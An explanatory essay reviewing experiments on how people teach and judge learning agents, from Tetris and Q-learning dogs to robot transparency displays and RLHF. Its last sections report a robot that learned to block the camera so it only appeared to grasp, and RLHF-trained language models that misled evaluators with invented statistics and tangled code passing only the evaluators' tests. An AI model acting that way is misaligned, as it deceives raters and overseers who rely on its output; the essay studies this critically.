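In 2013, Li, Hung and colleagues asked people to train a program to play Tetris (*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*). The program used TAMER, a method that learns only from the trainer's feedback and gets no reward from the game. When the trainer presses a key for "good" or "bad", the program counts it as +1 or −1 for the piece it has just placed. From these scores it builds a model that predicts how much the trainer will approve of each possible placement. It chooses the placement with the highest predicted approval, without looking further ahead.

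One group of trainers saw only the game. Another also saw a bar graph of the agent's uncertainty about each move, and a third saw a similar graph of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. The program calculated uncertainty by comparing the current position with the three most similar positions in which the trainer had already given feedback:

$$U = 0.55\,d_1 + 0.30\,d_2 + 0.15\,d_3$$

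Here d₁ is the distance to the most similar position with feedback, and d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the next two. If these are 2, 4 and 6, the uncertainty is 3.2. When the trainer then presses a key, the current position becomes the nearest one with feedback, at a distance of 0. The other two distances become 2 and 4, and the uncertainty drops to 1.2, whether she pressed the right key or the wrong one.

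People trained their agents over the internet, as often as they liked for a week. The researchers then ran each finished agent without its trainer. The percentages in the table are relative to the group that had no graph.

| | No graph | Uncertainty graph | Performance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Time spent training | – | 128% more | 220% more |
| Pieces placed during training | – | 274% more | 565% more |
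| Feedback given | – | 390% more | 165% more |
| Lines per game without the trainer | 927 | 645 | 1,242 |

People who saw either graph trained for longer and gave more feedback. But neither group's agents differed significantly from those of the group without a graph (p = 0.27 for the performance graph and 0.24 for the uncertainty graph), so Li and colleagues' tests don't support the conclusion in their abstract that only the performance graph improved the agent. The differences are in the direction they describe, but with so few trainers they could easily be due to chance.

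The difference in how people taught is better established. Trainers with the uncertainty graph gave about 1.3 times as much feedback per piece as those without a graph, while trainers with the performance graph gave about 0.4 times as much, judging by the averages in the table. Li and colleagues explain this with the management saying "you get what you measure", meaning that people try to improve whatever figure they are shown and neglect the rest. A trainer can shrink an uncertainty bar by pressing any key in an unfamiliar position, so she may end up trying to shrink the bar instead of teaching the agent to play well.

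To check this, the researchers compared the positions in which each group gave feedback. After the first 600 pieces, trainers with the performance graph concentrated on a fairly narrow range of positions. Those with the uncertainty graph responded to many more, including stacks piled high in the middle, where the researchers doubt that feedback helps. Within the uncertainty group, trainers who gave feedback on a narrower range of positions had better agents. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers looked for it after seeing the results, and one of the things it explains, a gap in performance, may not be real.

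The graphs also differed in what they revealed. The uncertainty graph gave a crude view of the learner's state, since an unfamiliar position isn't always worth learning about. The performance graph showed only what a patient trainer could have counted for herself. It probably worked by giving her a score to beat, so its effect on training time is better evidence about motivation than about transparency. Li and colleagues also asked trainers how they felt about the agent, but do not report the answers.

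### The favourite student

In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) let teachers see the learner's estimates. They analysed the lessons of 749 people, each of whom trained three cartoon dogs to walk home along a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. After every step, the teacher used a slider to give a reward or punishment between −1 and 1. A "brain scanner" showed the dog's estimates for going left and right from each tile, and which way it preferred to go. The lesson succeeded once the dog preferred to go right from all four tiles, and failed if that hadn't happened within 40 steps.

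The task is harder than it looks because the dog starts next to the door. A teacher who rewards it for going home will never see it on the other tiles, so she has to teach it to go left, away from the door, and then undo that lesson tile by tile on the way back. The best possible strategy takes 11 steps on average.

Four of the six kinds of dog used ordinary Q-learning. People were most successful with the one that had a discount factor γ of 0 and a step size, or learning rate, α of 0.9. Chuang and colleagues call this dog the teachers' "favorite student". Because γ is 0, the dog considers only the reward its teacher has just given. An α of 0.9 means that each new estimate of a move's value is 90% latest reward and 10% old estimate. If the teacher rewards a move with 1, the dog's estimate goes from 0 to 0.9. If she then punishes the same move with −1, the estimate falls to −0.81, so a single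 punishment reverses what the dog learned.

A dog that takes future rewards into account can react in a way that makes no sense to its teacher. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the dog steps onto a tile where its best estimate is already 0.9. The teacher disapproves and gives a reward of −0.5. The dog adds the discounted value of the new tile, 0.9 × 0.9, to her reward, so its estimate for that step rises from 0 to 0.9 × (−0.5 + 0.81), or 0.28, even though she punished it.

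Half of the teachers also had a live preview. As they moved the slider, the display showed how the estimates would change if they chose that reward. The table shows the share of dogs that people trained successfully.

| Type of dog | With preview | Without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0 | 51% | 47% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.1 | 47% | 47% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.45 | 37% | 35% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 22% | 25% |
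| Adds up the rewards for each move | 30% | 33% |
| Averages the rewards for each move | 27% | 26% |

The dog that averages its rewards is better evidence on whether a large step size helps than a comparison of the four Q-learning dogs, which all had a step size of 0.9. It also ignores the future, and averaging is equivalent to Q-learning with a step size that shrinks from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 as rewards for the same move accumulate. People succeeded with it only about half as often as with the favourite student, probably because its early lessons are hard to undo. After two rewards of 1, it takes three full punishments to turn its estimate of the move's value negative, compared with one for the favourite student.

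The preview made no significant difference to the success rate (p = 0.42). Among people who succeeded, those with the preview needed about two fewer steps, out of a typical 22. Both groups saw the dog's estimates throughout, so the experiment shows only that a preview adds little for someone who already has the display. Chuang and colleagues infer that it isn't very important for a teacher to see the "guts" of the agent, but testing that would require a group that saw only the dog. A preview of one number also wouldn't help much with the main difficulty, which is realising that the dog has to walk away from the door first.

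Chuang and colleagues also prove that a teacher with complete knowledge of the learner could teach any of these dogs equally fast. Some dogs were harder to teach because they didn't work as people assumed. People seem to assume that a student reacts strongly, immediately, and only to the teacher, which would also explain why teachers in the maze experiments mentioned compliance so often. But the student that is easiest to teach would learn poorly on its own. On the grid with the exit, an agent with γ at 0 would learn the value of only the last move, because no value could pass back to earlier moves. Nobody asked these teachers which dog seemed most intelligent, so the results only show which dogs were easier to teach.

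### Reasons for people who label examples

*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) added explanations to active learning, the method the robot Simon used to choose its questions. When the model asks for a label, it also shows the labeller its prediction for that example and what led to it. The dog's arrows and the Tetris graphs did not give reasons. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) still describes explainable active learning as an emerging approach.

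Ghai and colleagues recruited 36 people online to judge whether individuals from an American census earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve saw only the person's details, such as age, education and occupation. Another twelve also saw the model's prediction and confirmed or rejected it. The last twelve saw the prediction together with a bar chart of the five details that had influenced it most. Each bar showed the person's value for that detail multiplied by the weight the model gave it. An extra bar showed the "base chance", which always pointed towards a low income because most people earn less than $80,000.

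Each labeller taught two models, giving 20 labels to each. The early model had started with two labelled examples and was correct about 65% of the time by the end of the lesson. The late model had learned from 200 correct labels before the lesson and was correct about 80% of the time. The order was random, and labellers weren't told which model was better. Because one model was better, the experiment could test whether explanations made labellers' trust more accurate or only increased it.

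People who saw the reasons trusted the early model less and the late one more. Their trust changed significantly more between the two models than that of people who saw only the personal details (p = 0.03), and showing the prediction without reasons did not have this effect. Labellers who knew nothing about AI had very high trust in the models when they saw only the personal details, and seeing reasons lowered their trust to a more sensible level (p = 0.05). Each group had twelve people, so these results need repeating, but they are direct evidence that an explanation can help teachers tell a good learner from a poor one.

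The labellers could evidently judge some of the reasons, because they rated those for correct predictions higher than those for wrong ones (p < 0.01) without being told which predictions were correct. A model that has seen only a few examples may give a large weight to an irrelevant detail, and a labeller can find that absurd without knowing how the model works.

Reasons did not improve the labels, however, or make the model learn faster.

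| | Details only | With prediction | With prediction and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model: labels that were correct | 67% | 62% | 63% |
| Early model: labels that matched its prediction | 55% | 58% | 63% |
| Late model: labels that were correct | 54% | 59% | 55% |
| Late model: labels that matched its prediction | 48% | 56% | 60% |

People gave less accurate labels to the better, late-stage model because active learning asks only about hard cases once a model has mastered the easy ones. Their labels for this model were only slightly more accurate than chance, and 20 labels changed its accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. A labeller who found this stage hard might reasonably have concluded that the model was not making progress, so it is more impressive that explanations raised trust in it.

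Reasons also affected labellers differently depending on how much they knew about incomes, which the averages don't show. Ghai and colleagues measured this knowledge with a practice round. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding reasons helped more knowledgeable people label correctly and made less knowledgeable people do worse (p = 0.03). The less knowledgeable people were also more likely to agree with wrong predictions (p = 0.05). Ghai and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that a person's judgement stays too close to the first answer they see.

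The explanation persuaded these labellers without informing them, because a bar chart makes any prediction look carefully reasoned and they didn't know enough to recognise a bad reason. Their wrong labels didn't significantly harm the model, but each person gave it only 20 labels.

The same bar charts improved people's trust and misled them on some labels, possibly because labellers rated their trust after seeing 20 charts but chose each label after seeing one. Someone might notice over a whole lesson that the model's reasons are often strange and still find a particular one convincing.

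Reasons also increased the mental effort of labelling for people with some experience of AI (p = 0.04), perhaps because they examined the charts more closely. They made the task less satisfying for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking (p = 0.05). One labeller complained that all the information pointed to an income above $80,000 when the model had predicted the opposite. The labeller had missed or not understood the base chance, which outweighed everything else on the chart.

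The charts changed what people tried to teach. Labellers who saw only a prediction mostly commented on the person's job. Those who saw reasons tried to correct the model's weights, with remarks such as "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". The model learned only from the labels, so these corrections had no effect. The program in Sophie's Kitchen had similarly ignored the objects that players clicked on.

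Ghai and colleagues did not ask how intelligent the model seemed, but they mention Cakmak and Thomaz's finding that participants thought robots were more intelligent when the robots asked about features, such as whether something has to be red. Talking about features may therefore impress teachers, but the finding may not carry over from a robot's question to a bar chart.

### Observers who saw reasons, actions or numbers

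In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) asked observers directly about the intelligence of robots. They showed people videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The same Q-learning program chose the moves for all three robots, and the moves were identical. The robots differed only in how they "thought out loud".

One robot gave reasons in English, such as needing to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced its action, for example "I will stand still". The third displayed the program's current estimates for its five possible actions as unlabeled numbers. Observers ranked the robots on intelligence, understandability, friendliness, how confident they were in the robot, and how willing they would be to give it a second chance after a failure.

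The observers were 96 students on a university AI course and 83 online workers who had no knowledge of programming or AI. The students ranked the robot that gave reasons as the most intelligent, followed by the one that gave numbers and then the one that announced its actions. They ranked the numbers above the announcements (p = 0.01) even though they found the numbers harder to understand (p = 0.002). The online workers also found the numbers hardest to understand and had the least confidence in that robot, but they had no detectable preference among the three robots on intelligence.

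In their written answers, many students took the numbers as a sign that the robot was following an algorithm, which all three robots were doing. Some thought they could use the numbers to find faults in the robot, although most couldn't say what the numbers meant. Some of the online workers took their own confusion as evidence that the robot was intelligent. One wrote "I deemed it to be intelligent" because its output was incomprehensible.

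This display is the clearest case of an explanation that impressed people but taught them little. A few students worked out that the robot always took the action with the highest number, but even a correct reading shows only that the robot values one action more than another, not why. Contrary to the usual argument for transparency, the robot seemed intelligent to some observers because they could not see how it worked.

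The reasons in English are somewhat suspect too, because a translation program produced them by imitating how people explain such moves, as if a person had been steering the robot. The robot had only compared five numbers. Ehsan and colleagues asked people how understandable they found each robot, but didn't test whether they could predict what it would do next. The reasons, one of which was a joke about "biwinning", may have helped people predict the robot's actions, or they may only have been pleasant to read.

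Because the three robots were equally competent, any difference in their intelligence rankings came from presentation. But the rankings may exaggerate these differences, because observers had to put the robots in order even if they thought them equally intelligent, and the researchers had told them to pay special attention to the explanations. The rankings also don't show how large the gap between first and second place was.

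### Observers who saw a robot's plan

Weizenbaum thought that a program would stop seeming intelligent once someone explained it. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, came close to testing this by showing observers the decisions of a small tracked robot that searches a space for people. Its program consists of six "drives", including ones for roaming, avoiding obstacles, detecting humans and sleeping to save its battery. Each drive has a priority and a condition that triggers it, and a more urgent drive can interrupt a less urgent one. If the roaming robot comes too close to a wall, for instance, the obstacle-avoidance drive takes over and makes it back away and turn.

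The display showed the drives as a diagram and highlighted whichever was active. In one experiment, 45 people watched a video of the robot, about half of them with the display. In another, 55 adults watched the robot itself at a science centre in Bristol, with the display sometimes on and sometimes off. Afterwards they described what the robot was doing and why, and a researcher scored their answers for accuracy.

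| | Video, no display | Video, display | In person, no display | In person, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of their account (0 to 6) | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said it was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rated intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

(The accuracy scale for the experiment in Bristol should run to 8, because the researchers restored a question that they had dropped from the other one, but the paper prints 6.)

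The display made people's accounts much more accurate in both experiments (p = 0.007 for the video and 0.001 in person). But among those who watched the video, the share who said they understood the robot's objective barely changed, even though their accounts improved as much as those of the people in Bristol. By contrast, some of the students who taught the PR2 felt they understood the robot better when they didn't. Asking people whether they understand a robot is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether they do.

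Judged intelligence did not change significantly in either experiment. Both averages rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if understanding the agent made it seem less intelligent. Combining the two experiments gives an estimated rise of 0.14 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.3 to a rise of about 0.6. A small fall is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

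This counts against a strong version of Weizenbaum's claim, though the display was a weak test of it. Observers saw the robot's priorities but not how the program calculated anything, and many still misunderstood the robot. One person with a scientific or technical degree thought it might be making a 3D map and preparing to throw something into a bucket. People this confused would hardly think they could have written the program themselves. The robot also seemed less impressive to begin with. Observers without the display gave it a middling score, while some of ELIZA's users believed it understood them.

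There is little sign that opposite reactions cancelled out, with some observers disappointed by the simple plan and others impressed that the robot had one. If they had, ratings should have varied more with the display than without it, but they varied only slightly more in the video experiment and by the same amount in person.

Wortham and colleagues expected people who saw the display to describe the robot in less human terms, but in the video experiment those people were more likely to say that it was thinking. The result was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the experiment in Bristol did not reproduce it (p = 0.50). The researchers suggest that people assume moving around a room is easy, and are surprised by how many decisions it takes. They also suspect that people reserve "intelligent" for conscious decisions, or aren't sure what it means when applied to a robot, which would explain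 why so many ratings fell in the middle of the scale.

A robot can also reveal its plan through speech. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot speak aloud as it selected each behaviour, and they report that this improved understanding about as much as the visual display had.

The names of the drives may also have influenced the result. "Detect Human" and "Protect Motors" sound like deliberate aims, so the display may have encouraged observers to think about the robot's goals while also revealing how simple its program was. An experimenter could separate these effects by showing one group the usual names and another group the same diagram with only the conditions, such as "heat sensor on and obstacle near". If the names make the robot seem more intelligent, the group that sees only the conditions should rate its intelligence lower.

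## What teachers and observers say in their own words

Ratings don't show why a teacher thought one agent more intelligent than another, so several researchers have also asked for reasons. Teachers most often wrote that an agent seemed intelligent because it had done what they told it to. They mentioned transparency less consistently, sometimes as a reason for calling an agent intelligent and sometimes only as a reason for being frustrated with it.

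### Reasons for preferring the advice agent

Feigh and Krening asked the 24 teachers in Radiation World to explain their ratings of the advice and critique agents. The main reasons they gave for their intelligence ratings were compliance, immediacy and effort, meaning how much input the agent needed. Three teachers' comments on the advice agent were partly about how well it performed. One wrote that it "followed my comments and completed the task multiple times", another thought it "seemed to learn faster and recover from mistakes faster", and a third said it could do the tasks "with minimal effort".

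Teachers' main reasons for frustration included a lack of transparency, a feeling of powerlessness, and limits on what they could tell the agent. One teacher "did not understand how the critique would use my inputs". Another felt "powerless to direct future actions", especially when the agent was about to jump into the radiation. A third wanted to give the critique agent more complex advice.

Only the first of these complaints is about transparency. A display of how the program used each "bad" might have satisfied that teacher, but the teacher who felt powerless would still have had to watch the agent jump.

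### How transparency became design advice

Feigh and Krening nevertheless tell designers that transparency increases perceived intelligence. They reach this conclusion because the meaning of "transparency" changes over the course of their slides, as does the meaning of "immediacy".

| Label | On the questionnaire | As a reason teachers gave | As advice to designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediacy | The agent follows advice as fast as the teacher wants | The agent learns quickly | Comply immediately |
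| Transparency | The teacher understands what the agent is doing | The teacher understands why it made its choices | Comply immediately |

Teachers named compliance as a reason for thinking an agent intelligent. If an agent becomes transparent by complying immediately, their comments are also evidence about transparency. This evidence supports building agents that obey promptly, but it gives no reason to expect the same effect from an explanation or a display.

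Feigh and Krening may also have merged the reasons teachers like an agent with the reasons they think it intelligent. In their conference paper on perceived intelligence, they list compliance, responsiveness, effort, transparency, robustness and the complexity of the instructions as influences on it. The slides list the same six as what makes teachers like an agent, and Georgia Tech published most of them as attributes that people want in a robot learner. But a teacher can dislike an agent she doesn't understand without thinking it stupid.

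Some further evidence supports the advice. The advice agent had higher average ratings for both transparency and intelligence. The slides list only the main reasons teachers gave for their intelligence ratings, so a few teachers may have mentioned transparency. Georgia Tech also reports that people were drawn to the advice agent because they could see it adjusting in real time. But the follow-up experiment varied only how the agents responded to advice, and did not test transparency separately.

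### Answers from the mazes

In the maze experiments, teachers ranked all four agents by intelligence and by how easy they were to train. Srivastava and colleagues then asked them why, sorted the answers into ten categories, and reported the results as percentages. The table leaves out two categories that few people mentioned.

| Reason | Dry maze: intelligence | Dry maze: frustration | Water maze: intelligence | Water maze: frustration |
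|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 67% | 67% | 47% | 50% |
| Transparency | 43% | 33% | 7% | 23% |
| Immediacy | 38% | 33% | 30% | 47% |
| Randomness | 33% | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| Less instruction | 24% | 29% | 27% | 13% |
| Memory | 24% | 10% | 17% | 3% |
| Effort | 14% | 24% | 0% | 7% |
| Improvement | 0% | 0% | 17% | 7% |

Srivastava and colleagues report 24 participants, but the percentages for the dry maze fit 21 respondents. For example, 9 out of 21 is 43%, but no whole number out of 24 gives that figure. Three people may have left the question blank.

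In the dry maze, transparency ranked second among the reasons teachers gave for how intelligent the agent seemed. Srivastava and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to conclude that the top reasons were the same as in the visible world, where they were compliance, response time, the amount of instruction needed and randomness. This ranking is the best evidence from teachers' own answers for Feigh and Krening's advice, which was published three years earlier.

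The pattern did not hold in the water maze, where only two of the 30 teachers named transparency as a reason for the agent's intelligence. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, gives a probability of about 0.004 for a difference at least this large if the true rates were equal. Multiplying that by ten, because any of ten categories could have shown a striking difference, gives about 0.04. The changes in compliance and randomness are small enough to be due to chance.

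### Why transparency might matter less near water

Srivastava and colleagues don't explain the drop, so any explanation is conjecture. Perhaps the water gave teachers something more important to judge than whether they understood the agent. Five teachers in the water maze gave improvement as a reason for calling the agent intelligent, while none in the dry maze did, which suggests that the water maze teachers paid more attention to results.

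Some teachers still noticed transparency. Seven people in each maze gave it as a reason for frustration. If the drop is real, it seems to be in how much teachers connected understanding an agent with thinking it intelligent, which fits the idea that results had become more important.

Another possibility is that the agents differed less in transparency in the water maze. People who explain a ranking tend to mention whatever separates the things they ranked, and the choice of agent accounted for about half as much of the variation in transparency ratings there as in the dry maze. But the figure for frustration ratings fell by a similar amount, and people still gave transparency as a reason for frustration.

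The change could also come from how the researchers sorted the answers. The ten categories add up to about 2.5 reasons per person for intelligence in the dry maze and 1.9 in the water maze. Teachers may have written less about the water maze, or the researchers may have assigned fewer categories to each answer. The two mazes also had different teachers. A study could deal with both problems by having the same people teach in both mazes and having researchers sort the answers without knowing which maze they came from.

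### One answer, several labels

Suppose a teacher writes, "I pressed left and it went left straight away, so I knew it had understood me." A researcher could count this as compliance, immediacy, transparency or all three. Another answer, "Half the time it did something else," could be about compliance or randomness. The percentages therefore depend partly on whether the researcher puts each answer in every category that fits or only in the most obvious one.

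Srivastava and colleagues don't say what counted as a remark about transparency, or whether a second person would have sorted the answers the same way. The 43% figure could be too high if it includes several teachers who only meant that the agent obeyed them. It could also be too low if some teachers counted under compliance valued obedience because it showed that the agent was listening.

The researchers stress that they did nothing to suggest answers to the teachers. But each teacher had already filled in the same questionnaire four times, once after each agent, and it asked about transparency, immediacy, performance and frustration. The questionnaire therefore gave the idea of transparency, if not the word, to any teacher who would not have thought of it on her own.

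### Noticing a cue and being influenced by it

Free answers are good evidence of what people noticed and could put into words. Compliance was the most common reason given in both mazes and one of the main reasons in Radiation World, so teachers clearly paid attention to it. People also mentioned things the questionnaire did not cover, such as whether an agent remembered earlier advice.

The comments are much weaker evidence of what caused the ratings. A teacher can't report an influence she is unaware of, such as being tired by the time she met the last agent. If she liked an agent for some other reason, she may remember its obedience and forget the times it ignored her. And if every agent had been equally obedient, few people would have mentioned obedience, however much it mattered to them.

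In the dry maze, it is hard to tell from the teachers' stated reasons what caused their intelligence ratings. Transparency was the second most common reason they gave, yet the agent they rated most transparent was not the one they rated most intelligent. Transparency may have influenced these teachers less than they thought. More likely, many of them were explaining why they had put the probabilistic agent last, since they rated it lowest on both transparency and intelligence. Transparency would then help explain which agent seemed least intelligent, but not which seemed most intelligent.

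The researchers could check this with the data they have. If transparency influenced the nine teachers who named it, transparency scores should predict intelligence scores better among those nine than among the other twelve. With so few people, only a large difference would show up.

### What observers think is going on inside

Teachers asked to justify a ranking talk about how the agent treated them. Hilpert and colleagues studied observers, starting with nine interviews in which people watched a Q-learning agent cross a frozen lake in a simple computer game and imagined helping to teach it. The researchers asked questions such as "What do you think is going on in the brain of the agent?"

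The researchers split the interviews into 264 statements and found four common themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it makes decisions and how it learns. Decision making was the most common, with 50 statements. Together, the four themes account for 127 statements, just under half. Observers also talked about the agent's feelings and what it could see, but too rarely for these to become themes.

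A larger study followed, in which 34 people watched two learners, the cleaning robot on a grid and a robot arm that had to push a box of medication across a table to a patient. The arm learned with a neural-network method suited to continuous movements. Each person watched three clips of each robot, from the beginning, middle and end of its training, and answered one question per theme after every clip. The researchers divided the 816 responses into 1,105 statements.

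| Theme | What observers inferred | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Completing the task, doing it well, learning about the surroundings, or no goal | "Map the area out in more detail" |
| Knowledge | What the task is, how to do it, where things are, or no knowledge | "it has learned what furniture is" |
| Decision making | Undirected, based on experience, based on expected results, or absent | "mostly moves at random" |
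| Learning mechanisms | Exploring, feedback, reasoning, or no learning | "the robot learns by practicing" |

The answers changed as the robots improved. Early on, people often said that a robot lacked knowledge or was trying to learn about its environment, but by the last clip they rarely said either. Observers also rated all four themes as relevant to the robot's learning, and rated them as more relevant over time.

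The second study is weaker confirmation than it seems, because its questions already contained the themes. Someone who is asked what goals a robot has will usually name one, so answers that denied the robot such abilities are more informative than answers that credited it with them. Some people said they saw "no evidence of learning" or didn't think the robot was making decisions. One researcher did most of the sorting of answers into themes. Hilpert and colleagues reviewed the themes with senior colleagues and at a workshop, but they did not measure whether another researcher would have sorted the answers the same way.

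### Plans that the program did not have

Many observers saw a strategy where there was none. One said that the cleaning robot had "split the room into four quadrants" to learn where the obstacles were. Its program stores a separate estimate for each move from each square and doesn't represent quadrants. An interviewee thought the agent on the ice wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its rewards didn't depend on safety.

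Another interviewee said that the agent had moved two tiles to the right on its first try and "realized it was not a mistake". This is how a person would learn, but not how Q-learning works. In the standard version of the game, only reaching the goal earns a reward. If every estimate starts at zero, the temporal-difference error for a safe step on the first try is

$$\delta = 0 + \gamma \times 0 - 0 = 0$$

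so the step changes nothing. Falling into the lake changes nothing either, because it also earns 0 and ends the attempt. The agent would have to reach the goal before any of its estimates could change.

Some observers also misread repetition, saying that a robot repeated movements because it had decided they were successful. But apart from any random exploration, the cleaning robot makes the same move whenever it is on the same square with the same estimates, whether or not that move has ever worked.

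The videos may have encouraged some of these mistakes. Hilpert and colleagues saved a copy of the cleaning robot's program after every 500 attempts and made the videos from these copies. If a video shows one attempt per copy, a robot that breaks a vase in one scene and avoids it in the next has made about 500 attempts in between. An observer could reasonably conclude that it had learned from a single accident. A teacher who works with a robot in real time would see much slower progress and might judge it less intelligent.

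Everyone had read a simple introduction to reinforcement learning, but observers explicitly mentioned it or machine learning in only eight cases. Hilpert and colleagues suggest that designers build explanations around the ideas people already have, for example by showing whether a robot is repeating something from experience or aiming for an expected result. The researchers did not ask how intelligent the robots seemed.

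### Questions teachers ask during the lesson

Teachers also reveal what they want to know through the questions they ask a learner. For *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021) recorded ten people teaching a learner to build walls out of coloured blocks on a simulated table. A researcher played the learner over a video call, following a script. The learner said whenever it had learned something, in words such as "I have learned the concept".

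Teachers often tested the learner even after being told that it had learned something, evidently because this didn't show them what it had learned. One built a wall and asked, "Is this a wall?" Another asked the learner to describe the result of its own actions. The learner was more informative when it failed. If an instruction contained a single unfamiliar idea, such as "right of", the learner named it, so the teacher knew what to explain next.

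A question a teacher asks during a lesson doesn't depend on her memory or on her theory of why she preferred one agent to another, but it is still open to interpretation. These teachers knew that a person was playing the learner, and Ramaraj and colleagues did not ask them how intelligent the learner seemed. Teachers also test pupils they think highly of, so a test is not necessarily a sign of doubt.

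## People who judge language models

A teacher who doubts a block-building learner can ask it to build another wall. The people whose ratings train language models, the programs behind chatbots, usually have less evidence. They read two answers to a question, choose the better one and go on to the next question. Developers often collect these choices before training the model, so a rater may never see how it responds to her choices. In that case, compliance, which teachers in the earlier experiments mentioned more than anything else, can't affect her opinion. She has to judge the model by its answers, and training makes it better at producing answers that people like her approve of.

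### How comparisons become a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the method with simulated robots and Atari video games. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the one in which it does better. A second program, the reward model, learns to score clips in a way that predicts her choices:

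$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Here r(A) is the total reward the program predicts for clip A. If it scores A at 2 and B at 1, it predicts a 73% chance that she will choose A. If she chooses B, the program lowers its score for clips like A and raises it for clips like B. The agent then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize this predicted reward. To train a language model, developers replace the clips with written answers.

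The reward model saves a great deal of human time because it can score behaviour that nobody has watched. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, a simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons. A person made these comparisons in less than an hour, while the robot practised for the equivalent of 70 hours.

The formula includes the person's choice but not whether that choice was right. A model can therefore get more reward by giving better answers or by making bad ones more convincing. Suppose a language model answers half its questions correctly, and raters approve 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 60%. If it becomes more persuasive and raters start to approve 70% of its wrong answers, its approval rate rises to 75%, although half its answers are still wrong. Without becoming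 more persuasive, it would have to answer 87.5% of the questions correctly to reach the same rate. Training rewards both changes equally, so the model is likely to learn whichever is easier.

Christiano and colleagues took some account of what raters could see. They told raters, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and asked those who judged Atari games to play each game for five minutes first. The standard robot tasks penalise an agent for using too much force in its joints, but the researchers removed this penalty because raters can't see force in a video.

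New comparisons during training also let raters correct habits that the agent had just developed. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start, these captured only part of what people wanted. The agent in the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people who judged the clips saw a flat picture and couldn't tell how far the hand was from the object.

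The robot could learn this without any notion of deceiving people. While practicing, it would have tried many positions, including one that looked like a grasp on the screen. People preferred clips of that position, so the reward model scored it highly and the robot repeated it. A person standing beside the robot would have seen the gap at once.

OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. The lines are a very simple form of designed transparency. They should have lowered people's opinion of the robot, because they exposed a failure, but OpenAI doesn't report how much they changed people's judgements.

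### Training that raised approval more than correctness

A language model's mistakes are harder to expose than a gap between a hand and an object. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard training on human preferences, makes them even harder to expose. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known correct answers.

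In the first task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test (34 on average). The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 engineering and computing students to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

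The reward came from a different source in each version of the experiment. One reward model for the reading task was trained on judgments of similar arguments by people who had no time limit. Another was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

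Correctness barely improved in any of the three versions, but evaluators approved more of the output.

| | Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong output that they accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

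In the first column, the rise in approval understates the problem. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, evaluators would have accepted about 11 more wrong answers in every hundred and about 5 fewer correct ones, a net rise of 6. In programming, the same calculation suggests that nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. The 58.5% error rate is also worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

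Lack of effort doesn't explain why the evaluators did worse. Readers used the full three minutes before and after the model's training, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for most people, including nine of the ten programmers, but the statistical evidence is much stronger for reading (p = 0.003 with either reward) than for programming (p = 0.049).

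The trained models misled people differently in the two tasks. In the reading task, the original model's arguments for a wrong answer were often easy to reject because they contradicted themselves or cited evidence that made no sense. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more plausible. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it, but the model had made up the statistics.

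In programming, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read. They used fewer separate functions and had a more tangled structure, so evaluators gave up following the logic and relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the original model's program. Yet the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote, while the original model's failed the evaluator's first test.

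These results complicate the idea that a clearer learner seems more competent. In the reading task, evaluators approved answers more often when the arguments became easier to follow, but in the programming task they did so when the code became harder to follow. In both cases, they lost the signs they had used to recognise mistakes.

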